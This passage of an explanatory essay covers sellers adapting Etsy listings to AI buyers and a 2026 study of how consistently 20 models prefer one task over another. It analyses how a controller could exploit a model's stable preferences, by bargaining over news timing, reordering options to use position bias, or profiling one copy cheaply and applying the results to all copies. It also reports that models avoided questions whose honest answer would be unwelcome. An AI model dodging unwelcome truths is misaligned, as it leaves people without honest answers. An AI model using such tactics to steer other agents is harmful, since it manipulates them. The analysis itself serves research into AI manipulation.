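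The timing also fits. Usable information jumped after the release, then declined, and rose again once ChatGPT could search live listings in late 2024. It did not clearly increase in categories such as art and collectibles, where buyers may dislike AI. Frey and Ethayarajh do not call their estimate a causal effect, because other things changed on Etsy over those years. Sellers may also have copied successful listings without thinking about machines.

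The measure tracks how predictable the AI buyer's decision is from the text, and a predictable decision can be a rejection. The word "junk", for instance, made decisions much easier to predict, but GPT-5-mini selected only 27% of the listings that contained it. The increase therefore does not prove that sellers got AI buyers to buy more.

At first, the evidence that people lost nothing was indirect, such as steady spending per buyer. Frey and Ethayarajh have since reported a human study that found little or no change in the information people could use. If that is right, shoppers would have no reason to notice or object to the change.

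### Are models' preferences stable enough to exploit?

Changing a model's context can sway one decision, but a controller that wanted to offer early news in exchange for something else would need the model to prefer early news consistently. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently 20 models chose between paired tasks. They made each model begin the task it chose so that its choices had consequences.

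The preferences were typically strong enough for a model to choose the most popular kind of question over the least popular about 97% of the time. Nearly every model most preferred questions resembling what it wrote when free to write anything, and all 20 tended to avoid recommending products or judging ethical questions. More capable models had stronger preferences and were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles make an agent easy to exploit with a money pump, so the more capable models would be harder to exploit in that way on these tasks.

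AI systems with stable preferences would be easier to bargain with. An agent that reliably prefers one task to another might accept something worse in exchange for the task it prefers. If a model had an equally stable preference for early news, a controller could bargain with the timing of disclosure in the same way.

Several models also strongly tended to choose an option because of its position in the pair. Wang and colleagues removed this tendency statistically to find the underlying preferences. A real controller would be dealing with a model that still had this tendency, and might find it easier to reorder the options than to learn the model's preferences.

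None of these tasks tested whether a model would give anything up to hear a result sooner, later or in steps. The closest finding is that the models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. But that news was bad for the person asking, and a model reluctant to deliver bad news may have no preference about when it receives bad news itself.

Asking a model which date it prefers for receiving news would not settle whether it cares about the timing. It has learned from human writing about suspense and dread, and might describe those feelings without acting on them. But a model that imitated an anxious patient so consistently that it gave up points to avoid early news could be influenced in the same way as the patient, whether or not it felt anything.

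A controller could study such a preference more easily in a language model than in people, whose tastes differ so much that it would have to study each person separately. Copies of a model differ only in their context and in the randomness of their answers, so the controller could offer one copy thousands of gambles and apply the results to every other copy. Wang and colleagues spent about $800 on model calls for their whole study. The controller might have to start again with each new model, though, because the 20 models in that study agreed only moderately about which kinds of professional work they preferred.
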